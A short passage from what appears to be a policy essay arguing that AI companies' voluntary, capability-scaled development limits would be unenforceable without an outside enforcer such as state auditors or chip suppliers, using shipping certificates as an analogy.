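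The companies' proposal has the same weakness if it covers only American developers. Their limits, which would tighten scrutiny as systems became more capable, look more like the ceiling than the steady limit. A company that cheated would gain customers as well as a technical lead. The others could then drop their own limits, but they have no equivalent of the port authorities that detained tankers without the right certificate. Governments do have an equivalent, and state auditors or chip suppliers might eventually do that job. Until then, the limits would depend on each company believing that the others were keeping them.
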